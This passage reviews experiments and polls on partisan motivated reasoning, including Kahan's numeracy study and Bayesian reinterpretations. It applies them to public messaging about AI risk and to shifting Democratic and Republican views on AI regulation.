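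The students could tell the plans apart. Cohen gave the same plans to 54 more liberals, and those who saw no party information preferred the generous one, by 4.75 to 3.31. Those who did see it preferred the harsh plan with Democratic support to the generous plan with Republican support, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party just as closely as the rest. In a third study, of 31 conservatives, those who saw the parties' positions said they had read the report as carefully as the others, and they remembered about as many details.

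These were small groups of committed young partisans, and the report quoted politicians' arguments as well as the vote. In a follow-up with 29 liberals, Cohen removed the quotations and told some of them only that Democrats opposed the generous plan. Support fell from 5.20 to 4.07, compared with a fall from 4.75 to 3.20 when the report included the quotations. The students also noticed when politicians acted out of character. Whatever their own politics, they rated the generous plan higher than the harsh one when Republicans were the sponsors, by 4.94 to 3.70.

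The politicians Cohen described had split almost perfectly along party lines. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus varied the size of the split in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They asked people about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They told some participants that the parties were far apart on the issue and others that they were not, and also varied the strength of each side's arguments.

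Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus ran an experiment with 26 versions, the smallest of which had 44 participants. People moved towards their own party's position, and rated its arguments as stronger, only when they had read that the parties were polarised. Polarisation also made people more confident in their opinions, even though they had relied less on the substance. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results and reports an attempt to reproduce them with large language models, which did not behave much like the people.

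A party symbol can affect people's judgement even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* (2018), Guilbeault, Becker and Centola showed 2,400 Americans a NASA chart of Arctic sea ice and asked them to forecast its extent in 2025. The ice had been shrinking for decades, but an upturn at the end of the line misled some people into forecasting growth. At first, about 40% of conservatives and a quarter of liberals got the direction wrong.

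The participants then saw the average forecast of a few others, in groups that mixed liberals and conservatives, and could revise their own. In groups that saw no mention of politics, well over 80% of both liberals and conservatives ended up forecasting the right direction, and the difference between them disappeared. In groups that saw the Democratic donkey and the Republican elephant on the screen, the difference remained. This was because participants took less notice of each other's answers and so learned less from them, rather than because they were unable to read the chart.

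### Whether good reasoners are more partisan

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Kahan and other colleagues looked for the odd pattern among good reasoners. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of science and skill with numbers. They compared people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom (who lean Republican) with those who favoured equality and community (who lean Democratic).

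Overall, people with higher test scores were very slightly less worried. Concern rose a little with scores among the egalitarians but fell among the hierarchical individualists, so the two groups disagreed most at the highest scores. That fits the theory, but a survey cannot show that reasoning caused the division. People who know a lot about science may also have read more of what their own side writes about the climate.

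The 2017 study was an experiment designed to get round this. Each participant saw four numbers from a fictional study and had to say what they showed. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, reprint one version:

| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| **Cities that banned concealed handguns** | 223 | 75 |
| **Cities that did not** | 107 | 21 |

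At a glance the ban looks like a failure. Crime went up in far more of the banning cities than it went down (223 against 75), and in more banning cities than non-banning ones (223 against 107). But there were more banning cities in the first place, so the right comparison is between proportions:

$$\frac{223}{223+75}\approx 0.75 \qquad\qquad \frac{107}{107+21}\approx 0.84$$

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better. The researchers swapped the column headings for other participants, which reversed the right answer. Another group saw the same numbers presented as results for a skin cream that might cure a rash or make it worse.

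Kahan and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults, and 59% got the answer wrong. On the skin cream question, people who were better with numbers did better, and their politics made no difference. On the gun question, people did better when the right answer suited their side. This advantage was 25 percentage points among those who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly. The researchers argue that people who could do the sum did it only when they disliked the obvious answer. When they liked the obvious answer, they accepted it and made the same mistake as everybody else.

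The result became famous, but the extra 20 points had a margin of error of 16. Later attempts to reproduce it have mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one earlier success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan had objected that some of the failed studies used small, untypical samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was good enough. They also tested four other divisive topics besides gun control.

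Their participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. Baker, Patel and colleagues had reported both results in *Interpreting politically charged numerical information* (2020). In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 Americans data on masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found no partisan difference, even though these topics were about as partisan as any in those years.

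There is little reason to think cleverness makes people more partisan. The evidence is stronger that people read data somewhat more accurately when they like the answer, though this smaller bias does not appear on every topic. Bad arithmetic may cause more mistakes than this bias does. Yu and Opfer showed 1,000 people the figures both as a table and as shaded lines of equal length, which make proportions easy to see. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines, whichever side the data favoured.

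### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay named this *Solution Aversion* in a 2014 paper. They had Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, along with a proposed policy response. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market and green technology. The policy made little difference to Democrats' belief.

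Liberals did something similar in an experiment on violent burglary. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of such break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The 33-point difference looks like clear evidence of bias, since a carbon tax is in principle irrelevant to what the temperature will be, but it could also reflect distrust of the source. A Republican who sees a forecast beside a tax proposal may suspect that the forecasters wanted the tax, and may trust the forecast less for that reason. If so, the proposal made the source less credible, and a careful person could react in the same way.

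### The same results without bias

Most of the experiments so far are open to that charitable reading, which Druckman and McGrath set out in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They accept that partisans draw different conclusions from the same climate evidence, but argue that most studies cannot show whether motivated reasoning is the cause. People who wanted only the truth would also reach different conclusions if they started from different beliefs or trusted different sources.

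Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?* that when an experimenter changes a result so that it embarrasses Republicans instead of flattering them, the new result usually also conflicts with what Republicans already believed about the subject. People are more critical of surprising evidence even when politics has nothing to do with it, so the experimenter can't tell whether the political slant or the conflict with prior beliefs produced the reaction. The distinction mattered in Yu and Opfer's study, where they found the pattern from 2017 when they sorted people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity.

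Bayes' rule describes how far an unbiased person should change their mind. If $H$ is a claim and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence, shown on the left, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

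Suppose Dana thinks there is an 80% chance that banning concealed handguns cuts crime, and Rick thinks there is a 20% chance. A new study concludes that it does. Neither has heard of the researchers, so both think the study is equally likely to be sound, which would make its answer right, or botched, which would make its answer a coin toss. If the ban cuts crime, the study had a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 chance of reaching that conclusion. If the ban doesn't cut crime, the chance was 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises Dana's odds from 4 to 12 (a probability of 92%) and Rick's from 0.25 to 0.75 (43%).

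Rick and Dana are then asked whether the study was sound. Rick thinks a sound study had only a 20% chance of reaching this conclusion and an unsound one had a 50% chance, so he now considers the study 29% likely to be sound. Dana, by the same reasoning, says 62%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and Rick has moved 23 points towards a conclusion he doubted. But a psychologist who recorded only their ratings of the study would see two partisans judging it by whether they liked the result.

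In a 1987 experiment that Tappin and colleagues describe, the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical of the research than other people were, but they still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

Differences in trust can also make people's views diverge. Suppose Rick believes gun researchers publish only results that favour gun control. He would then expect the study to report the same result whether or not the ban worked, so for him the likelihood ratio is 1 and his estimate stays at 20%. Ron also starts at 20%. He trusts the study as much as Dana does, but he could not face his friends at the shooting club if he agreed with it, so he finds an excuse to ignore it.

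| | Before | Likelihood ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 3 | 92% |
| Rick, if he has no view of the researchers | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Rick, if he thinks they are one-sided | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Ron, who is protecting his place in the club | 20% | 3, which he ignores | 20% |

Surveys taken before and after the study could not distinguish the distrustful Rick from Ron, because in both cases the distance from Dana grows from 60 points to 72. But a campaigner would need to treat them differently, since Rick might accept the same finding from a sheriff or a gun-owners' group, whereas Ron needs some way to agree without losing his friends.

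The Bayesian account leaves open where Rick's distrust came from. If gun researchers have misled him before, it is reasonable. If he distrusts them only because his side does, the bias may have entered at an earlier stage. Even then, Kahan and colleagues partly defend him, because nobody can check most of science personally and people normally do well by asking others who share their outlook whom to believe. This habit misleads people mainly when their answer to a factual question has become a sign of loyalty to their side.

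### Experiments that can separate the two

One solution is to give people evidence whose reliability they know. Tappin and colleagues asked about 500 Americans how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. After each answer, the participant saw the word "true" or "false", knowing that it would be right two times in three. Someone who first estimated 60% and then saw "true" should raise their estimate to 75%, so the researchers could measure how far each person's new estimate was from the correct one and which side the error favoured.

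People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little sign that they leaned further towards their party. The method is limited, though, because motivated reasoning is supposed to happen when people interpret evidence or doubt its source, and a one-word signal of known accuracy leaves no room for either.

Researchers can also measure what people believed beforehand and adjust for it. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the advantage of a politically welcome answer shrank only from 9.3 points to 8.1, which is decent evidence that something besides prior belief contributed to it. Prior belief could still explain some of the remaining 8.1 points, since no survey question measures it perfectly, and a person who can't do the sum may sensibly guess the answer that fits what they already think.

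A third method changes people's motives without giving them new facts. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook used it in 2014 with an American energy law. According to Pate and colleagues, participants who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position than a comparison group did. The law and the arguments about it had not changed, so different trust in the evidence is a poor explanation for the shift. The party symbols beside the sea-ice chart work in a similar way, since they add no information about the Arctic.

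Cohen's welfare study is harder to classify. If 95% of the legislators in your party support a bill, that is real evidence about it, because they may know of merits or flaws that you don't. But it would have to be very strong evidence to outweigh a stated difference of more than $500 a month. The students' denials don't settle the matter, because people are often wrong about what influenced them.

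These experiments suggest that partisan motives affect how people judge evidence, but less than the early studies implied, and that ordinary caution about unfamiliar or distrusted sources also affects their judgments.

### Whether facts still move both sides

If partisan motives dominated, evidence would leave one party unmoved or even push it in the opposite direction. Guess and Coppock looked for the second reaction, called backlash, in three survey experiments and found none (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2020). Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) draws on many more experiments and reports that Democrats and Republicans who receive the same information usually change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts, but still disagree because they started with different views.

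Tappin, Berinsky and Rand then tested whether a party leader can block this movement, in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They gave 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. Learning the leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed as on those who didn't, so participants seemed to add the two influences together.

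This conflicts with Cohen's result, in which the content of the plan stopped mattering once people knew the parties' positions. The later experiment deserves more weight because it was far larger, covered two dozen issues and was not limited to strong partisans. It is also more hopeful, since it suggests that persuasion can still work when a party leader is hostile, though it is harder.

Parallel movement doesn't change the partisan gap, but it changes the level of support within each party, which politicians care about. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour a rule, and good information adds 12 points in each party. The gap is still 30 points, but 52% of Republicans now support the rule, so a Republican senator who votes for it has less to fear from his own voters.

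Survey experiments probably overstate how well such messages would work in everyday life. Participants have to read the message, whereas a television viewer can change the channel, so the experiments exclude people's selective search for information. The exposure is also brief. Participants in Stagnaro and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes on average, while a party can repeat its position for years.

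### An issue without party positions

According to Cohen, people are more likely to follow their group when a proposal's merits are unclear and the group seems relevant to it. Few people would change their mind about abortion because of one endorsement, and people don't consult their party about kitchenware. The merits of a new technical proposal, such as outside audits of AI developers, can easily be unclear, and politicians can make party seem relevant by turning the issue into a contest between the parties.

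Arguments have a better chance of persuading people before the parties divide on an issue. In the experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, people followed their party when they believed the parties were far apart. News coverage that exaggerates a modest disagreement between the parties could therefore help to polarise the public.

Politicisation can lower support for a technology before the parties have taken positions on it. In 2015, Bolsen and Druckman asked people about carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that most Americans had never had reason to argue about. Pate and colleagues report that scientific information raised support for the technology, while information that politicised the science lowered it. Corrections and warnings about politicised claims both helped to restore support. Clear policy details also seem to make people rely less on party cues. NOMIS Foundation's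 *Policy over party* (2026) describes new work by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, that found this effect but found no measurable difference from encouraging people to think harder.

Solution aversion suggests that the first remedy people hear about could affect whether they believe in the danger. Some conservatives may doubt a new risk if campaigners introduce it alongside a proposal for a large federal agency. Some people on the left may doubt it if the proposed remedy is to relax competition law so that big companies can co-operate on safety. Describing several possible remedies at once might avoid this, although none of these experiments tested it.

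The Bayesian and motivated accounts both imply that it helps at this stage to find credible supporters in both parties early. Under the Bayesian account, this works because each side hears the evidence from somebody it trusts, and under the motivated account, because the issue never becomes a test of loyalty. The students Cohen studied also gave more credit to politicians who acted out of character, so a Republican who supports a strict rule on business may persuade people whom a Democrat saying the same thing would not.

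Once the parties have split, the advice for campaigners depends on why partisans resist evidence. If the main reason is distrust, campaigners should keep presenting evidence and look for better messengers. If it is loyalty, more evidence will achieve little until people can accept it without seeming to change sides. The experiments in which both parties' supporters moved in parallel support continuing to present evidence, and the sea-ice experiment suggests presenting it without party symbols.

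## Experiments on how people respond to political messages about AI

People who tell pollsters that AI needs stricter rules may never raise the matter with a politician. A message about AI might therefore change what people want without putting pressure on a legislature, or it might prompt people who already agreed with it to act. A few recent experiments try to measure both effects, some run by academics and others by organisations that want the public to mobilise.

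### One politician, three speeches

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers surveyed 3,979 Americans, 3,701 Germans and 3,738 Italians in October and early November 2024, finishing just before the US presidential election. They preregistered the experiment, publicly recording their plan before collecting data. The Italian province of Bolzano helped pay for the study. The Rockwool Foundation Berlin, a research institute that pays Battiston's salary, published the results as a discussion paper, a format that often precedes peer review.

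In the control group, which read no message, only 24% knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The other participants each read one of three statements by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician forecast fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue, so they paid it more attention than most political speeches receive.

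The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and invited people to give reasons. They also offered three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement, and asked whether people would sign one. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change from those levels, in percentage points.

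| | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

As one would expect, the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention to about 71%, and the optimistic speech made people 8.3 points more likely to give pro-market arguments.

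The effects on support for particular policies were less consistent. People who read the pessimistic statement were more supportive of taxing robots than those who read the optimistic one, while the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 and 3.6 points respectively. But all three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on large technology companies. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's discussion that the messages did not increase demand for redistribution or regulation. Participants could choose as many policies as they liked, so perhaps reading any statement about AI led them to choose more.

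### Less willing to sign

The table only partly supports the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*. Willingness to sign fell after the optimistic and balanced statements, but did not measurably fall after the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaigner for AI rules would say. The experiment also did not politicise AI in the sense of starting a contest between parties, because each participant heard from only one politician, who had no party and no opponent.

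The drops are also small and uncertain. The significance level reported for the optimistic statement implies that the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The drop came from people who had no clear view beforehand of how AI would affect jobs. They may have taken a hopeful or uncertain forecast as a reason to wait, but the experiment did not test this.

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that the messages reduced polarisation. They mean that people who signed a petition became less likely to choose the optimistic or pessimistic one relative to the balanced one, not that the partisan gap narrowed. This can happen without anyone becoming more moderate. Out of every 100 people in the control group, about 16 chose the balanced petition, 17 the pessimistic one and 12 the optimistic one. If three of the 17 who chose the pessimistic petition had signed nothing instead,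 the balanced petition's share of signers would have risen from 36% to 38% without it gaining any.

Better evidence of moderation comes from which people changed their opinions. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised worries about jobs mostly among people who had started out optimistic, so people did not respond only to the statement they already agreed with. Responses did not differ significantly between left and right, which suggests that AI had not yet become a test of party loyalty in late 2024. Some groups, including people over 65 and those whose jobs were most exposed to AI, did become more divided after reading the statements.

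These results all concern what people said they would do. Across the whole sample, nearly 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% then did so on Change.org, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. The polling company did not let the researchers show the link when people made their choice, so it appeared at the end of the survey, and the researchers could not tell which statement each signer had read. A 3-point fall among the 2,773 people who read the optimistic statement is about 83 people. If one in fourteen of them would have signed, the statement led to about six fewer signatures, on one side of the argument or another.

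The balanced petition got 52% of the real signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. In a follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition least with anger and fear, so those who did sign were not mainly the angriest. Survey respondents expected the balanced and pessimistic petitions to attract the most support.

### Why politicians might hold back

Battiston and colleagues set out to explain why parties in Europe and the United States said little about AI in their platforms or on social media, even though most people expected it to destroy jobs and wanted politicians to do something. They suggest that populists look for issues on which they can take an extreme position, and are given little encouragement by the public's preference for the balanced petition. Mainstream parties of the left and right normally offer redistribution or regulation, but the researchers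 interpret their results as showing that frightening people about AI did not create much extra demand for either. No party yet knows who will gain or lose from the technology, so none can be sure which voters to court.

Other experiments they cite support the same conclusion. Borwein and colleagues found that candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of AI performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution, so a politician who relied on a familiar welfare programme might have gained little from workers' fear of AI.

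The explanation is plausible for 2024, but the experiment studied voters, so it cannot show why politicians behaved as they did. Its results also give politicians some reason to speak up, since the pessimistic speech produced the biggest rise in demand for intervention with no detectable loss of willingness to sign. By November 2026, American candidates were evidently talking about AI, and the NBC exit poll suggests that it mattered to many voters.

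### Which dangers people would act on

The speeches in that experiment were about the economy. Campaigners also want to know which themes to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk here means the danger that AI causes human extinction or something comparable.

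The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue openly in their paper that the public needs mobilising. However, they do not all have the same reason to want messages about existential risk to fail, and they say they take that risk seriously.

They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The simplest way to score a message is

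$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{times chosen as best}-\text{times chosen as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, and a score of zero means that people chose it as best and worst equally often. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about existential risk came last overall. They were last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract puts them last in every group.

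Forced-choice experiments can rank messages well, but they don't show how effective each message is. Suppose a message about jobs would get six people in a hundred to write to their senator and one about extinction would get five. If everyone slightly prefers the jobs message, it wins every comparison between the two, and its score doesn't show that they are almost equally effective. The scores would look the same if neither message got anyone to write, so researchers need a control group to tell whether either has any effect.

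Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One mental health message, in which AI had been a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, the mental health messages averaged zero. Better writing might also improve the results for messages about extinction, though probably not enough to beat those about jobs.

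Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a preregistered trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned material about different harms from AI to 3,467 British adults and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores compare the harms with each other and are not percentages of people who would act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

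Social Change Lab had earlier asked for $52,750 to run experiments of this kind, according to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a page on the funding website Manifund. In its proposal, the group promised evidence that "AI safety campaigners/advocates and funders can use immediately", and listed the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation among its supporters from the previous year. Some people will be suspicious when a group with climate funders finds that environmental harm is the most mobilising message. Preregistration helps here because it limits how far researchers can choose an analysis after seeing the results.

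The two studies had similar results for messages about extinction but not for messages about jobs. The American study included no environmental message to compete with the one about jobs, and the countries and methods also differed. Focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues may help explain the British result. People cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. But people who object to a data centre planned nearby know which company to oppose and can attend a planning meeting.

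Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to people they felt responsible for. However, Social Change Lab did not assign anger at random, and politically active people may just get angry more easily about many things. The news may also have had an effect, as more participants wrote angrily about children's safety in the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked.

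In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found that negative environmental messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies.

### Whether extinction gets in the way

Talk of extinction mobilises few people, and critics of the AI safety movement often say that it also draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

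Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or" between the two.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one harm makes people worry less about others. But even if people can be very concerned about every harm on a list, committees and newspapers can give attention to only a few at a time. The experiments measured concern, so they don't show whether a campaign about extinction would take time or money from a campaign about chatbots and children. They also don't show whether the extra concern would lead anybody to act, and the rankings give little reason to expect that people would.

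Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They took these ideas from other fields and admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. A simpler possibility is that many participants think extinction is unlikely. If so, a more relatable story would not help much without a more convincing argument.

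They propose campaigning on near-term harms and then asking for rules that would also reduce catastrophic ones. A campaign prompted by the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot could demand testing before release, outside audits and legal liability, all of which might also apply to a dangerous frontier model. They concede that such a campaign could instead end with age limits and parental controls. No experiment has tested whether campaigns on near-term harms can win the broader rules, and Leicht's worry that attention could produce the wrong law would apply here. Winning them would be harder still with the environmental harms that did best in Britain, because the obvious remedy for a data centre's water use is a planning rule, which does not change how the model behaves.

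### Messages with a party's name on them

Most of these studies avoid party labels. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, supported by the Minderoo Foundation as a partner, combined a YouGov survey of more than 2,700 British adults with live tests of five policy messages. Diffusion says it found language that works for supporters of both the Greens and Reform UK, a party of the populist right, but wording that appeals across parties may stop doing so once one party adopts it. Brodeur compared a scientist with a journalist as the messenger and found little difference, though most people don't feel loyal to either profession as they might to a party.

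*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a preregistered American study, comes closest to testing party cues. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, to see whether partisans discount such information when it concerns their own side. The researchers also asked whether governments should immediately stop and forbid the development, training and use of powerful AI systems for the time being. In one group of 1,477 participants, who on average rated Republicans 5.4 out of 7 and Democrats 2.45, about 41% said yes.

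That is a striking level of support among people who lean Republican, but it does not measure how firmly they hold the view. The study linked the parties to misconduct, so it could not show whether those people would change their minds if they learned that Democrats had sponsored a moratorium. A limited search found no experiment that attaches a party's or leader's endorsement to an AI policy, though one may exist.

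Such an experiment would be easy to run. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of Republicans favour outside audits of AI developers, a good argument adds 8 points, and learning that the party's leader opposes audits takes away 15. If the two effects add up, as they did on the 24 issues that Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested, support among Republicans who receive both messages will be 53%. If the argument has no effect once people know the leader's position, as Cohen's welfare study would suggest, support will be 45%. The difference matters to a campaigner deciding whether to keep arguing for audits after a party leader has opposed them.

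### From a survey to a campaign

The effects of a single message may not last. Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference in what the groups wanted from government. If these people were spread evenly across the four groups, the follow-up could have missed a lasting effect of less than about 5 points. Even the pessimistic speech had initially moved demand by only 6.7 points, so much of that effect could have persisted undetected. Donald Trump had also won an election in the meantime and the German government had fallen, which may have drawn people's attention elsewhere. A real campaign repeats its message for months, which could sustain an effect or make people lose interest.

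Real campaigns also have opponents, but none of these experiments set two sides against each other. The closest substitute is the balanced statement, which raised demand for intervention but lowered willingness to sign a petition by 3.5 points. An industry that wanted to prevent regulation might therefore be able to do so by persuading people that the issue is complicated. But one politician calmly weighing both sides is very different from two parties attacking each other, which could make people angry. Anger was the only emotion associated with action in the British trial.

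Signing a petition takes little effort, but even so the results depend heavily on the set-up. More than a quarter of Social Change Lab's participants signed one, compared with about 3% of Battiston and colleagues' participants, who had to follow a link to another website. A change in attitudes may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured attitudes and real petition-signing separately in two preregistered British experiments with 17,950 responses. They warn against assuming that findings about one carry over to the other. They studied persuasion by AI chatbots, not messages about AI, but the warning also applies to predicting letters to Congress from a rise in support for regulation.

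Public opinion may also have changed since the fieldwork. All four main studies were finished before the AI incidents of summer 2026, and Battiston and colleagues collected their data almost two years before them. Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for their ranking implies that it could date quickly. They argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, citing Google searches for "AI regulation", which were close to zero until news coverage in August 2025 of a 16-year-old's suicide. If messages about loss of control did poorly because people could recall few examples, an incident in which AI systems visibly escaped control should make those messages more effective. But if the problem is that people find extinction implausible, a smaller accident might make little difference. Showing the same 18 messages to a new sample would be a cheap way to test this.

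## What surveys show about AI, party and priority

Each message experiment measured public opinion at only one time. Pollsters have asked Americans some of the same questions about AI for several years, and in that time Democrats and Republicans have swapped positions on a number of them.

### How the parties swapped places

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Republicans were initially more concerned than Democrats. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were mainly concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, closing a 13-point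 gap. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) gives Pew's figures for June 2026 as 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans, which made Democrats the more concerned party.

Most of this does not show in the national totals, which had 50% of Americans mainly concerned in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern since 2021 had happened by 2023. The 2021 figure is not fully comparable with later ones, because that year Pew opened the question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

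Confidence in the government as a regulator shifted more. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, the shares were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People probably judge "the government" by who runs it. Pew had already found in March 2025 that Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the US (54% against 36%), while Republicans trusted the US more.

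The change of president explains less well why opinions of the companies also shifted. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans had equally little confidence in American firms to develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey that asked about confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, that confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall level hardly changed.

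Views of individual AI firms can also differ by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports on the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, in which OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point, some months after the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Voters may have taken a party cue from the president's enthusiasm for the industry and his quarrel with one company, though none of these surveys tested that. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found, however, that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

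Some of the swing could be sorting, since these polls do not follow individuals. Worried people may have stopped calling themselves Republicans. Better evidence on this point comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February–March and June–July 2026. In the full samples, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The survey covers too short a period to explain what happened after 2023, but it shows no sign of the parties diverging on regulation in the first half of 2026.

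Even that modest conclusion needs a margin of error, and the margin on a gap is wider than the one pollsters print for the whole sample. It is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{d\left(\frac{p_D(1-p_D)}{n_D}+\frac{p_R(1-p_R)}{n_R}\right)}$$

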